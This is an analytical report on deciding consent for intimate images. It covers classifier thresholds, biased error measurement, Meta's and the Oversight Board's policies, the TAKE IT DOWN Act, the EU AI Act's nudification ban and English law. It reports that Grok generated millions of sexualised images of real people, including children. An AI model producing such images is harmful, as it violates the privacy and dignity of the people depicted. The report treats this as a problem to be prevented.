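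A refusal can be right and still leave the user without help. In their study of apology letters to a controlling boyfriend, Chang and colleagues found that models refused less often in Catalan, French and Spanish than in English, but recognised the controlling behaviour more often. A woman who gets a bare refusal may understand her situation no better than before. An operator who counts only refusals would miss how often the models recognised the controlling behaviour.

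### Error rates that measure only the reported cases

To apply the threshold, an operator has to estimate p, and much of the available data comes from people who complained. Statisticians call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares this to verification bias in medicine, where doctors know for certain who has a disease only among the patients they chose for a definitive test. For consent, the definitive test would be to ask the depicted person, but a platform usually hears from her only if she has found the picture and reported it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields with this problem.

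The resulting errors can be large. Suppose victims report 3,000 of the 10,000 violations in the upload example. The classifier catches 90 percent of those but only half of the 7,000 that nobody reports, perhaps because it learned from reported cases. An operator who tests it only on reported cases will measure 90 percent recall, but it catches 6,200 of the 10,000 violations, so its true recall is 62 percent.

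The classifier flags 55,700 pictures. The same operator will mistake the 3,500 unreported violations among them for false alarms and conclude that only 2,700 of the flagged pictures, or 4.8 percent, lack consent, when the true share is 11.1 percent. If the operator considers a false permission ten times as bad as a false refusal, the platform should remove flagged pictures when more than 9.1 percent of them lack consent. The operator's underestimate will therefore lead the platform to stop removing them when it should continue.

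The victims in reported cases probably also differ from those in unreported ones. In the victim survey, a man from Mexico said his ideas about masculinity had kept him from seeking help. If many men don't seek help for the same reason, a classifier trained on reports will have few examples of abuse against men.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often do not solve the problem. They suggest filling in some missing labels from cases where experts decide consistently. This is risky for consent, because moderators can agree with one another and still be wrong. Checking a random sample of unflagged pictures would reveal some missed violations, such as those with an incriminating caption that the classifier overlooked. For the rest, someone would have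 to find the depicted people and ask them, and many would not welcome a message from a stranger about their intimate pictures.

### Who bears the mistakes

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the upload example, the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of consensual pictures. It could be flagging 3 percent of most people's pictures but 23 percent of those from a group that posts a tenth of the total. That group would then suffer 46 percent of the wrongful removals. If the classifier overestimates p for one group, applying the same threshold to everyone does not make the policy fair.

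In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined a hypothetical moderation system and feared this outcome for drag performers, transgender creators and queer sex workers. They also observed that creators learn to censor themselves because they expect removal. Four people's concerns about a hypothetical system can't show how often such mistakes happen, but an operator could find out by measuring false flags separately for each group.

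People who post often are also more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. If each consensual picture had an independent 5 percent chance of a wrongful flag, someone who posted 50 of them would have a 92 percent chance of at least one. A sex worker might post that many in a few weeks, and a platform that suspends accounts after repeated flags could cut off her income even though every picture was consensual.

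False permissions mainly harm women. Women appeared in 98.9 percent of the images that the helpline reported for removal in 2025, and Fontana and colleagues classified 80.9 percent of the people in the sexualised Grok pictures as feminine-presenting. A search for nudity, like Facebook's, can also miss pictures that some minorities consider intimate, such as one of a woman without the hijab she normally wears. The helpline logged 39 reports of such pictures.

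The measured error rate also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Annotators in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that training-data filters had flagged and 91.3 percent of the text that guardrails had flagged. Their reasons could conflict, since they wanted some sentences about sex workers removed as demeaning and others kept so that sex workers would remain visible. The study is about filtering text, not judging consent, but annotators who label pictures could disagree in much the same way.

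### Review, delay and narrower action

A system can abstain when it is likely to be wrong and pass the case to a human expert, instead of allowing or blocking the content. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) surveys models that do this. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains the classic version, Chow's rule from 1970. If either mistake has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the model should abstain whenever the probability of consent is between 20 and 80 percent.

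The same reasoning works when the losses differ. If a review has a loss of R and the reviewer is always right, review is the best option when p is between R/M and 1 − R/K. For example, if K is 1, M is 20 and R is 0.25, review is best when p is between 1.25 and 75 percent. The flagged uploads, at 15.4 percent, are within that range. Removing one of them has an expected loss of about 0.85, more than three times the loss from reviewing it.

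Real reviewers make mistakes, and they may make many when judging consent. If a reviewer misjudges the same share e of consensual and non-consensual pictures, the expected loss per flagged upload is about 0.25 + 3.92 × e. With an error rate above roughly 15 percent, review is worse than removing everything the classifier flagged. A reviewer who sees only the picture the classifier saw may well exceed that rate. Review is more useful when the reviewer has extra information, such as the account's history or a way to contact the depicted person.

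*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found similar limits in a case study from environmental AI. When a missed case was assigned a cost of 5 units, sending cases to reviewers had a slightly higher cost than full automation. The cost with review was 19 percent lower than full automation when a miss was set at 10 units and 78 percent lower at 100. But review improved accuracy only when the reviewers were right often enough. Accuracy was 92.7 percent without review. It rose to 93.6 percent with reviewers who were right 95 percent of the time and fell to 91.3 percent with reviewers who were right 90 percent of the time.

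Review also takes time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) observes that the cost of keeping a post waiting for moderation is proportional to the views it collects, which are uncertain. A platform can prevent those views by holding back a flagged picture until someone has reviewed it. Most consensual posters would wait only a few hours, but someone advertising a live show that evening could lose her audience.

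Limiting a picture's reach can also be better than removing it or leaving it fully visible. A platform might let the account's existing followers see a doubtful picture but keep it out of search and recommendations. Suppose this prevents 80 percent of the harm from a violation and harms a consensual poster a tenth as much as removal would. At the 20-to-1 ratio, this is the best of the three options when p is between about 0.6 and 18 percent. For the flagged uploads, it reduces the expected loss from 0.85 to 0.70.

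Platforms already limit visibility in this way, but they do not always tell the user. EFF received many complaints about posts that platforms had quietly suppressed. Thomas describes a sexual health educator whose Instagram account appears in search only if someone types her full username. Users cannot appeal a restriction they do not know about, and the ability to appeal is one of the main reasons for thinking that false refusals do less harm than false permissions. The calculation for narrower action therefore holds only if the platform tells the user what it has done.

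### Why ordinary edits have the opposite default

Suppose a user asks an image generator to brighten a photograph of his hiking group. Probably nobody in the group gave permission, so consent is probably missing on Dougherty's view, which requires people to express it. Let p be 90 percent, as it was for the requests to sexualise a photograph. A brighter picture would hardly harm anyone, so M might be a twentieth of K. The threshold is then about 95 percent, so the generator should make the edit. It should refuse to undress one of the hikers, even though the probability of missing consent is the same.

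If a hiker had written to the user "please don't edit pictures of me", p would be higher, and so would M, because acting against someone's known wishes is worse than acting without asking. The generator might then have good reason to leave her out of the edit.

Most requests are much less serious than the ones that make the news. Roughly 3 percent of Grok image conversations sexualised a real person, which would be too few to justify refusing every request, even at the 20-to-1 ratio. A generator has access to the request, so it can apply the low threshold to sexualised requests and a much higher one to the rest.

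The possible harm varies just as much with sound and text. Removing background noise from a recording of someone's grandmother is unlikely to harm her, but a clone of her voice could help a fraudster. An assistant that summarises a friend's messages for the person who received them reveals nothing new to that person, but one that helps publish them could humiliate the friend.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its potential harm, as the small clothing changes in the Grok study showed. A generator should therefore set the threshold based on what the finished picture would show, including the effect of any earlier edits.

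## Who must show what when an image is already online

Suppose the woman from the earlier example finds that her former partner has posted the photograph. She says she never agreed to this, and he says she did. The platform cannot tell from the picture who is right, so the outcome depends on its default rule for cases where nobody can show or rule out consent.

If a platform presumes consent until told otherwise, the picture stays up unless the person depicted objects, which she can do only if she knows about the post. If the platform presumes that consent is missing for a whole class of material, such as sexual pictures of identifiable people, the uploader has to show that she agreed. If she posted the picture herself, she has to show that she is the person in it. A platform can also remove pictures on notice. The person depicted still has to find the post and complain, but her word is enough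 to have it removed, and the uploader then has to prove that she consented, if the platform lets him.

Platforms combine these rules. Meta removes sexual imagery by default, with some exceptions, to keep people from sharing non-consensual or underage content. It could therefore remove a nude photograph the woman had posted of herself, and proving her consent would not bring it back, because the nudity policy applies whether or not the depicted person agreed. On Facebook and Instagram, consent matters mostly for milder pictures, such as one of a woman in lingerie, which Meta might otherwise leave up for adults.

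### Meta's test for missing consent

Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy prohibits NCII that meets three conditions. The imagery must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person in it must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. There must also be a signal that the person did not consent to the sharing. Meta accepts these signals:

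- a vengeful context, such as a caption, comment or page title
- an independent source, such as law enforcement records, media reports or a survivor's representative
- a report from the depicted person, or from someone with the same name

A classifier can estimate from the picture whether somebody is nearly nude or in a bedroom, but the signal that she did not consent has to come from the surrounding words or from other people. If the caption is neutral and neither the police nor the press is involved, the depicted person normally has to report the picture herself. The rule about names presumably lets Meta compare the name on the account that reported the picture with a name in the post. That check is simple, but it would accept a report from a stranger who shares her name and reject one from her closest friend.

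Meta has a similar rule for private sexual conversations. If the former partner posts the woman's messages instead of her photograph, Meta looks for a vengeful or threatening context, an independent source, or a report from her.

"Creepshots" are secretly taken pictures that focus on someone's body. Meta's policy does not require a report from the person depicted, because the picture and post may contain evidence that the person did not consent. A moderator has to decide that someone took the picture secretly and that the poster meant to mock, sexualise or identify the person in it.

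### An eight-second video on Instagram

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second, reportedly AI-generated video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The Oversight Board, which ruled on the case in June 2026, found that Meta had missed several chances to review the video. The day after it was posted, Meta's software identified it as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but the company did not prioritise it for human review. A few days later, two users reported the video as pornography, and no one reviewed their reports. One of them appealed to Meta, which did not review the appeal either, and then to the Board.

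This user told the Board that the video impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account, but the poster was still using her image to make sexualised content.

Meta's experts examined the video only after the Board raised the case. They left it up but restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication, such as a user report, that the woman was "a real person". It also said that a report from her would have made the video a violation, because her clothing counted as near nudity under the NCII rule.

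The lack of a report is weak evidence that a woman is fictional. Most people in the victim survey described earlier had not reported the abuse to an agency, the police or a platform. If a woman had a 50 percent chance of being real, and 40 percent of the real women in such videos reported them promptly, the lack of a report would lower that chance to about 38 percent. A woman who has left Instagram is even less likely to see the video and report it.

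The Integrity Institute says the users explicitly reported the video to Meta as non-consensual impersonation. The Board says they reported it as pornography, and its account mentions impersonation only when describing the appeal to the Board. If the Board is right, Meta had less information at first than the institute suggests. But Instagram's standard form had no separate category for AI-generated sexual impersonation, and a specialised form that covered deepfakes was available only to residents of Texas and Florida.

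### "Non-consensual by default"

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It found that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default" and recommended that Meta add sexualised AI impersonation of real people to its list of signals.

Other groups wanted a broader presumption. The Integrity Institute argues that once someone reports that a picture shows a real person without consent, the poster should have to prove otherwise with a verifiable opt-in record, a documented agreement or proof of being the person in the picture. The institute considers this especially important for AI-generated content. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, recommends in *Consent at the Centre* presuming that consent is missing from realistic sexual impersonations of identifiable people, even those made from pictures the people themselves had published.

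A stricter rule would require evidence before anyone could post. In a comment the Oversight Board published on the case, Stacey Kelly-Maher notes that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, lists this as good practice for intimate content.

The Board's presumption settles whether the woman consented, but someone still has to establish that she is real, which was the point Meta had relied on. The Board wants moderators to look for signs of impersonation in captions, comments and page titles. If they find none and the poster has disclosed the use of AI, they may conclude that the person is fictional. This protects people who invent characters, but a video of a real woman would also stay up if the poster disclosed the use of AI and did not name her.

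Her friends might recognise her anyway. The Board therefore proposed connected accounts, which would let a user designate trusted friends, relatives or associates to report NCII on her behalf. This might not have helped the woman in the video, since she no longer had an account to designate anyone from. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from any user who recognises a person without an account, as had happened here.

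The Board also considered letting users register their faces so that software could flag possible uses of their likeness. It rejected the idea because facial recognition raises serious concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias, and disproportionately affects marginalised communities. The Integrity Institute shares these concerns but thinks Meta could test a strictly opt-in version, used only to prevent abuse and independently audited for bias. Meta might have learned from a match that the video resembled a real woman, but not whether she had agreed to it. Without face matching, Meta relies on someone who knows her to see the post.

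### What Meta did with the Board's 2024 advice

In 2024, the Oversight Board decided two cases about explicit AI-generated images that resembled female public figures, one from India and one from the United States. Silicon UK's *Meta Ordered To Clean Up AI-Generated Porn By Oversight Board* reports that the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up the image of the Indian woman and upheld its removal of the other. The Board was also concerned that Meta automatically closed some appeals about image-based sexual abuse, and said that even a 48-hour wait for review can be harmful.

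Public figures are more likely to get press coverage that signals whether they consented to an image. A private person is unlikely to get any coverage, so its absence is almost no evidence of whether she consented. According to WITNESS, the Oversight Board told Meta in 2024 to stop using media coverage as a proxy for whether a victim had been harmed.

The Board had also asked Meta to treat AI-generated or otherwise manipulated sexual content as a signal of missing consent, even if the picture was commercial or not from a private setting. In October 2025, Meta added AI-generated imagery to its definition of NCII. An AI-generated picture could now count as NCII, but the depicted person or someone else still had to provide a signal that consent was missing. In its 2026 decision, the Board said that Meta had "reframed" the recommendation without implementing it.

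The Board also recommended replacing the word "derogatory" with "non-consensual" in Meta's ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Meta said it did not expect to do this, and WITNESS counts the answer as a refusal. "Non-consensual" describes the wrong more accurately, but changing the word alone could make the rule harder to enforce. Meta treats such pictures as inherently unwanted and removes them without a report from the depicted person. A moderator can often judge from a picture whether it is derogatory, but would need a report, some other signal or a presumption to decide whether it is non-consensual.

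### Meta's objections to the 2026 advice

Meta has to respond to the Oversight Board's recommendations but does not have to adopt them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*. In September 2026, Meta told the Board that it was assessing all three new recommendations but did not consider the proposed signal "operationally feasible". Meta's policy still lists only the old signals.

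Meta argues that people sometimes share nearly nude AI-generated images with consent, for example when a woman posts one of herself in an affirming way. That is true, but the Board had proposed a signal for impersonation, and a woman who posts a synthetic picture of herself is not impersonating anyone. If a moderator mistook her for an impersonator, she could appeal and confirm her identity.

Because Meta enforces its NCII rule strictly, it also considers removal disproportionate in some of these cases and would rather restrict the picture to adults. The Board had already argued that an age restriction does not stop a picture from circulating or damaging the woman's reputation. One compromise would be to remove a picture on a presumption of non-consent but penalise the account only when there is further evidence.

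In its strongest objection, Meta told the Board that it cannot reliably check whether a third party who reports an image is acting for the depicted person, and that false claims could take down pictures that consenting adults had shared. A man who disapproves of a sex worker's account could claim to be her worried friend and report every picture on it, and if Meta believed him, she would have to defend each one.

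Connected accounts would reduce this risk, because the woman would have chosen the reporter herself. Meta says verifying authorisation at scale is still the main challenge. It would have to confirm that the account making the designation belongs to the woman in the picture, and let her cancel a designation easily. Otherwise a former partner she had once designated could report pictures she posts of herself. Still, checking a choice she has already recorded should be much easier than checking a stranger's claim to know her.

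The Board conceded that presuming AI-generated sexual images to be non-consensual may occasionally lead to the removal of one made with consent. It accepted this because leaving up non-consensual images does such severe harm. At the 20-to-1 ratio used earlier, the presumption is justified whenever more than about 5 percent of the images it covers lack consent. The share is probably far higher among sexualised AI impersonations of real people, so the concession barely weakens the Board's case. Nobody knows the share among ordinary lingerie photographs reported by strangers, so Meta has better grounds for caution there.

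A platform can also act on a stranger's report without removing the post. The Integrity Institute suggests that while a report awaits review, the platform should stop recommending the post, prevent people from resharing it and cut off any income from it. If a trusted account reports a new or little-trusted one, the institute would have the platform take the post down until someone has reviewed it. In the reverse case, the post would stay up during the wait. This would make it harder to attack someone from a throwaway account. But if a former partner posts an image from an account he has had for ten years, and the woman has to open a new account to report him, the image would stay up until someone reviews it.

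### Copyright reports and nudity reports on X

American copyright law already encouraged platforms to remove material when notified. The 2024 study *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* compared this with how X handled complaints about consent. Researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported each one either for copyright infringement or under X's policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed every image reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

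Hindi (2026), writing for the University of Michigan School of Information, where some of the researchers work, presents the result as evidence that legal pressure matters. This seems right, because a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from lawsuits, whereas X had no comparable federal duty to act on a complaint about consent. The study was a small test of one platform, done before the law changed, so it cannot show how X handles such reports today.

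Copyright is also a poor substitute for a rule about consent, because it normally belongs to whoever took the picture. The woman in the example could probably have used a copyright notice against her former partner if she had taken the photograph herself, but he took it, so the copyright is probably his.

### Removal on notice under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets depicted people demand removal without relying on copyright. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a process for requests. The Act covers public websites and apps that mainly host user posts or regularly publish NCII, but not email or broadband providers.

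Once a platform receives a valid request, US Congress gives it at most 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request must be in writing and contain:

- the signature of the depicted person or someone authorised to act for her
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual, with any relevant information
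- contact details

The woman in the example can therefore have the photograph removed without proving that she refused permission, which would be almost impossible if permission was never discussed. She has to find the post first, unless it is an identical copy of one she has already reported.

Prosecutors need much more evidence to convict her former partner than she needs to have the post taken down, which makes sense because he could go to prison. For a real photograph of an adult, they must show, among other things, that he knew or should have known that she could reasonably expect privacy, and that his post harmed her or that he meant it to. For a realistic fake, they must show that she did not consent to its publication. The fact that she sent him the picture is not enough to defend him, because Congress states that giving an image to one person does not establish consent to publish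 it.

The Act and Meta's policy cover different images. Meta's NCII rule does not apply when someone reposts a performer's paid video without her permission, because the video is commercial. The Act's removal process has no such exception, but it covers only images that show specified kinds of nudity or sexual conduct. A video in which a woman's underwear is visible for a few frames would probably not qualify, so the Act might not have helped the woman on Instagram even if it had been in force.

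### The risk of false notices

A rule that accepts the depicted person's word also makes it easier to lie. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, law professor Miers (2025) argues that Congress left out basic protections. People who file notices do not have to swear to them under penalty of perjury, and the Act has no penalty for making a false claim or pretending to represent someone. The uploader gets no chance to reply. The Act also has no rule for cases where a relative or an advocacy group files a notice and the depicted person disagrees with it. Miers expects most platforms to take requests at face value because they have only 48 hours to check who is asking.

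Platforms also have a financial reason to remove too much. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). Congress protects platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith, but gives them no matching protection if they reasonably decide to leave it up. A platform that values a user's post at $50 and expects the full penalty for wrongly keeping it up would keep a reported post only if it were more than 99.9 percent sure that the notice was invalid. Real penalties are much less certain, because the FTC has to discover the violation and choose to act, but the incentive still favours removal.

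The protection for removals may be narrow, because the US Congress limited it to removals based on facts that make it apparent that the picture was published unlawfully. If a platform removed a picture because of one unsupported statement, the uploader could argue that the statement didn't make this apparent. But few uploaders are likely to sue over a single post, so the limit probably won't make platforms much more careful.

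Experience with copyright suggests that some people will abuse the process. *Transparency Report Update* (2026), from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, says that people still exploit copyright notices and that bad actors increasingly use AI to do it. False notices about intimate images could be harder to detect, because a company can sometimes check who published a text first but has no similar way to check what two people agreed about a photograph.

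Miers's objections support some changes to the Act more than others. A penalty for knowingly false notices would do honest victims little harm, although some might worry about what would happen if a platform didn't believe them. Requiring proof that consent was missing would defeat the Act's purpose, because most victims have none. Letting uploaders reply after a removal would help people who post pictures of themselves, since they could confirm their identity and have the pictures restored. But uploaders should need some evidence, or a former partner could restore a photograph just by saying that the woman in it had agreed.

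Platforms can offer such a reply without waiting for Congress. The FTC advises them to give each request a number, accept requests from people without accounts, and tell the requester whether the picture was removed and, if not, why. It does not advise them to tell uploaders. It also encourages platforms to share digital fingerprints of removed images with other companies, which helps victims but could spread the effect of a false notice to other sites.

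### Enforcement since May 2026

Before the deadline, the FTC's chair wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, X, TikTok, Reddit and Automattic, about their obligations, according to CyberScoop. Enforcement began on 19 May 2026, when the FTC also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to remove pictures in time or have no process for removal requests.

The FTC later sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn pictures of clothed people into sexualised ones, saying they appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. In the template letter, the FTC says its staff have "reason to believe" the company is breaking the rule and have identified potential violations, which is less than a formal finding. These were also fairly easy cases, because an investigator can check a site for a removal process without deciding whether anyone consented to a picture.

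The Justice Department has used the criminal part of the Act. *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, reports that in June the department announced a criminal action involving websites that allegedly published AI-generated NCII, and that it had seized their domain names. The case did not involve the removal process.

In September, the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The agency does not appear to have sued any platform over the removal rule yet.

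There is also little evidence yet on how many notices are false. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to publish figures on TAKE IT DOWN requests in their regular transparency reports, so the public could see whether the warnings about abuse were justified. The number of removals alone would not show this, because a platform that accepts every notice will remove pictures even when the notices are false. Companies would also need to report how many uploaders disputed a removal, how many of them could show they were the person in the picture, and how often someone other than the depicted person had filed the notice.

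## Who must show what before an AI system makes or alters an image

When the woman's former partner posts the photograph, people may already have seen and saved it by the time the platform decides what to do. The decision is easier when his friend asks an image generator for a new picture of her, because that picture does not exist yet. If the generator refuses, she is no worse off and there are no copies to find. The friend can also ask her for permission first.

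This affects how cautious a generator should be. Under the earlier decision rule, where a false permission was 20 times as bad as a false refusal, the generator refused if the chance that consent was missing was above a threshold of 4.8 percent. Suppose that users who have consent can come back with proof, and that getting it is only a tenth as bad for them as losing the picture. The threshold then falls to about 0.5 percent. If the generator does not accept proof, people with consent lose the picture for good, and the threshold stays at 4.8 percent.

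A rule about creation also does not rely on the depicted person finding the picture. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, criticise European Union rules for acting only after the harm is done and leaving victims to find and report it. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six female members. But the count includes pages that put a link to an undressing tool next to a politician's biography, and leftover search results for pages that may never have held a picture. The researchers found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women.

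### The Grok episode

Around the turn of 2026, users of X used Grok to undress or sexualise people, including children, in photographs. By the estimate cited earlier, Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images.

In Britain, Ofcom opened a formal investigation, according to the law firm Kangs Solicitors. On 12 January the technology secretary said that creating or requesting such images would become a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) explains that platforms must take measures to keep users from encountering content that amounts to a priority offence. The government brought the offences themselves into force on 6 February.

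The conversations Fontana and colleagues studied are from February and March, so Grok was still fulfilling requests for sexualised pictures of real people after the British offences took effect, though many of the users were presumably outside Britain.

EU lawmakers responded by amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They cited the "widespread use" of systems that generate non-consensual intimate material as one reason for the change, but did not name Grok.

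### What the European Union prohibits

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 5(1)(ba) to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, this article has prohibited anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that makes or manipulates certain intimate material without the depicted person's consent. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, define the terms more closely. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they do not create duties by themselves.

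The ban covers only realistic material. Under recital 12 of the same law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), material is realistic if the person's face, voice or body looks or sounds credible, even if the setting does not. A believable nude of the woman standing on the moon would count, but a cartoon of her would not. The ban also applies to audio, so it covers a fake sexual recording in someone's cloned voice but not a birthday message in a grandfather's cloned voice.

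The person must also be identifiable, which a generator can often establish because the user has uploaded her photograph or typed her name.

The picture must show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini or removes a woman's hijab is therefore normally outside the ban, even if it humiliates her. Many of the Grok requests were for small changes to clothing or pose, so the 1,526 requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed are not a count of what the EU now prohibits.

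Finally, the depicted person must not have given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". Each of these words excludes something:

- **Freely given** excludes agreement that someone obtained by pressure or threats.
- **Specific** excludes permission for something else, such as taking the original photograph or making a different edit.
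- **Informed** excludes agreement from someone who did not know what the picture would show.
- **Unambiguous and explicit** exclude silence, a smile in the source photograph, and a guess that she would not mind.

These words come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The law also requires anyone who relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it, and lets people withdraw consent at any time. In effect, the EU has adopted the view of the philosophers who say that consent must be communicated, so a woman who would be delighted by the picture but has never said so has not consented under this rule.

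A source photograph that predates the request cannot meet this standard. A video of the woman describing the picture she wants and naming who may make it would be much better evidence, but few users will have one.

### Different tests for providers and users

Paragraph 1a limits the ban. The AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use one. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material, as with an app its makers advertise for undressing people.

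A provider of a general image generator breaks the ban only if two conditions are met. First, users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the banned material without significant technical modification. Second, the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. An isolated, unexpected result or a model's technical ability to generate nudes is therefore not a violation in itself.

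Recital 12 suggests safeguards a provider can use at every stage: cleaning its training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished pictures, restricting what users may do, looking for patterns of abuse and acting on complaints. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, including when users try foreseeable ways around them.

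A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. If an advertising agency asks for a beach scene showing its own model and the software unexpectedly returns a nude, the agency has not broken the rule. It may also use a generator without proper safeguards, as long as its purpose is lawful. A studio that relied on a convincing forged release could also argue that it did not intend to make non-consensual material.

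The friend in the example probably isn't a deployer, because the AI Act's definition leaves out people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban on use therefore applies mainly to businesses and other organisations. The provider must still have safeguards against his request, and national criminal law may apply to him.

### Edits that reveal nothing more

Under paragraph 1b, an edit does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity in the picture. Recital 12's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting the contrast or brightness.

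A generator has both the original image and the result, so it can check this by comparing what they show, without any information about consent. The comparison will sometimes be wrong, but it depends only on what is visible in the images.

Under the exception, the former partner could also have software brighten the leaked photograph without breaking this rule. He would still lack permission, but the rule bans making intimate material, and the photograph was already intimate. If he then posts the brighter version, the laws on sharing apply.

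Paragraph 1b is harder to apply to face swaps. If someone puts an actress's face on a porn performer's body, the body is no more exposed than before, so a literal reading might permit the edit. That reading is probably wrong, because the result is a new intimate picture of the actress, and recital 12 describes the exception as covering "mere enhancement". English law has a similar exception for edits that reveal nothing new, but avoids this problem by excluding edits that show a person who was not in the original.

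### What a provider that cannot verify consent has to do

The EU does not expect a general image generator to determine who has consented. The provider can block all realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people, and Article 5 does not penalise it for also refusing people who have consent. Its filters then need to recognise nudity, realism and a real person's likeness. These can be difficult to judge too, but they are at least partly visible in the request, the source photograph and the finished picture.

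Guessing at consent would be a poor substitute. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests to sexualise someone else's photograph, a classifier that caught 90 percent of the non-consensual requests still let 90 through. A provider that relied on this classifier would struggle to argue that its safeguards "reliably prevent" non-consensual pictures.

A provider that wants to offer intimate pictures of real people has to do more. Under Recital 12, where a system is intended for material under this prohibition, its safeguards should include means for "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". This wording makes sense if it refers to products for making intimate pictures of real people, which are lawful only when those people agree. It would not make sense for a system intended for non-consensual pictures, because no consent procedure could make that system lawful.

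A box that the user ticks to say "I have her permission" is unlikely to be enough, because the recital calls for the depicted person's own consent. The recital does not prescribe a method. A provider would also have to comply with the GDPR when it stores the proof, which might include her name, her face and the fact that she agreed to a sexual picture.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply. It is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers have therefore had to comply since 2 December without final guidelines. Until the Commission adopts them, a cautious provider that cannot collect consent from the depicted person should refuse the request.

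The possible fines encourage caution, at least among large companies. The maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that for small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, but a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined no more than €140,000. A small firm that makes most of its money from undressing people in images might take that risk.

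The Commission is also pressing the companies that help users find such tools. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. An app store can often recognise these apps from their makers' descriptions, without examining any pictures.

### Reasonable belief in English law

In England and Wales, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* makes it a criminal offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of another adult, meaning an image that looks like a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state. The prosecution must show that the person did not consent and that the accused did not reasonably believe the person had consented.

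Consent can be broader in England than in the EU because the Act accepts general consent that covers the act in question. If a woman tells her husband he may make any pictures of her he likes, that could cover a synthetic nude in England but might not be specific enough for Article 5(1)(ba).

A court decides whether a belief was reasonable by looking at all the circumstances, including any steps the accused took to find out whether the person depicted consented. The friend in the example took none, though he could have written to the woman. If her former partner had told him she was happy with the idea, a court would have to consider why he trusted an ex-boyfriend's word.

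The Act does not mention automated checks, but the same test suggests how a court might treat them. Suppose the friend runs her photograph through software that reports "likely consensual", then makes the picture and says he believed the report. He has taken a step, but it could not tell him what she wanted, because the software would have given the same report if she had told him not to make the picture.

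Assume, as before, that 90 percent of requests to sexualise someone else's photograph lack consent. Assume also that 80 percent of those use pictures that look just like the ones in consensual requests. Even the most reassuring photograph would then lower the chance that consent is missing only from 90 percent to about 88 percent, so it is not reasonable to believe that the person consented on the basis of the photograph alone.

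Software can help more when it reads something the woman wrote. If she sent the user a message in Portuguese asking him to make the picture, and an AI assistant translated it correctly, he would have good grounds to believe she consented, provided he knew the message came from her. The evidence would be her message, which the assistant only translated.

If an image generator displayed a warning that the woman depicted might not have consented, and the user went ahead without asking her, a prosecutor could use the warning to argue that any belief in her consent was unreasonable.

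A generator should refuse many requests for which no court would convict the user, because a criminal court has to be sure of guilt and the generator only has to decide whether to make a picture. A 30 percent chance that consent is missing is far too low for a conviction, but it is about six times the threshold for refusing at the 20-to-1 ratio.

The Act also makes it an offence to request such an image, whether or not anyone makes it. This clearly covers someone who asks for an image on a public forum. It may not cover a private prompt to a generator, because under the Act a request must be directed or available to a person. If the generator produces the image, the user may well have committed the offence of creating it.

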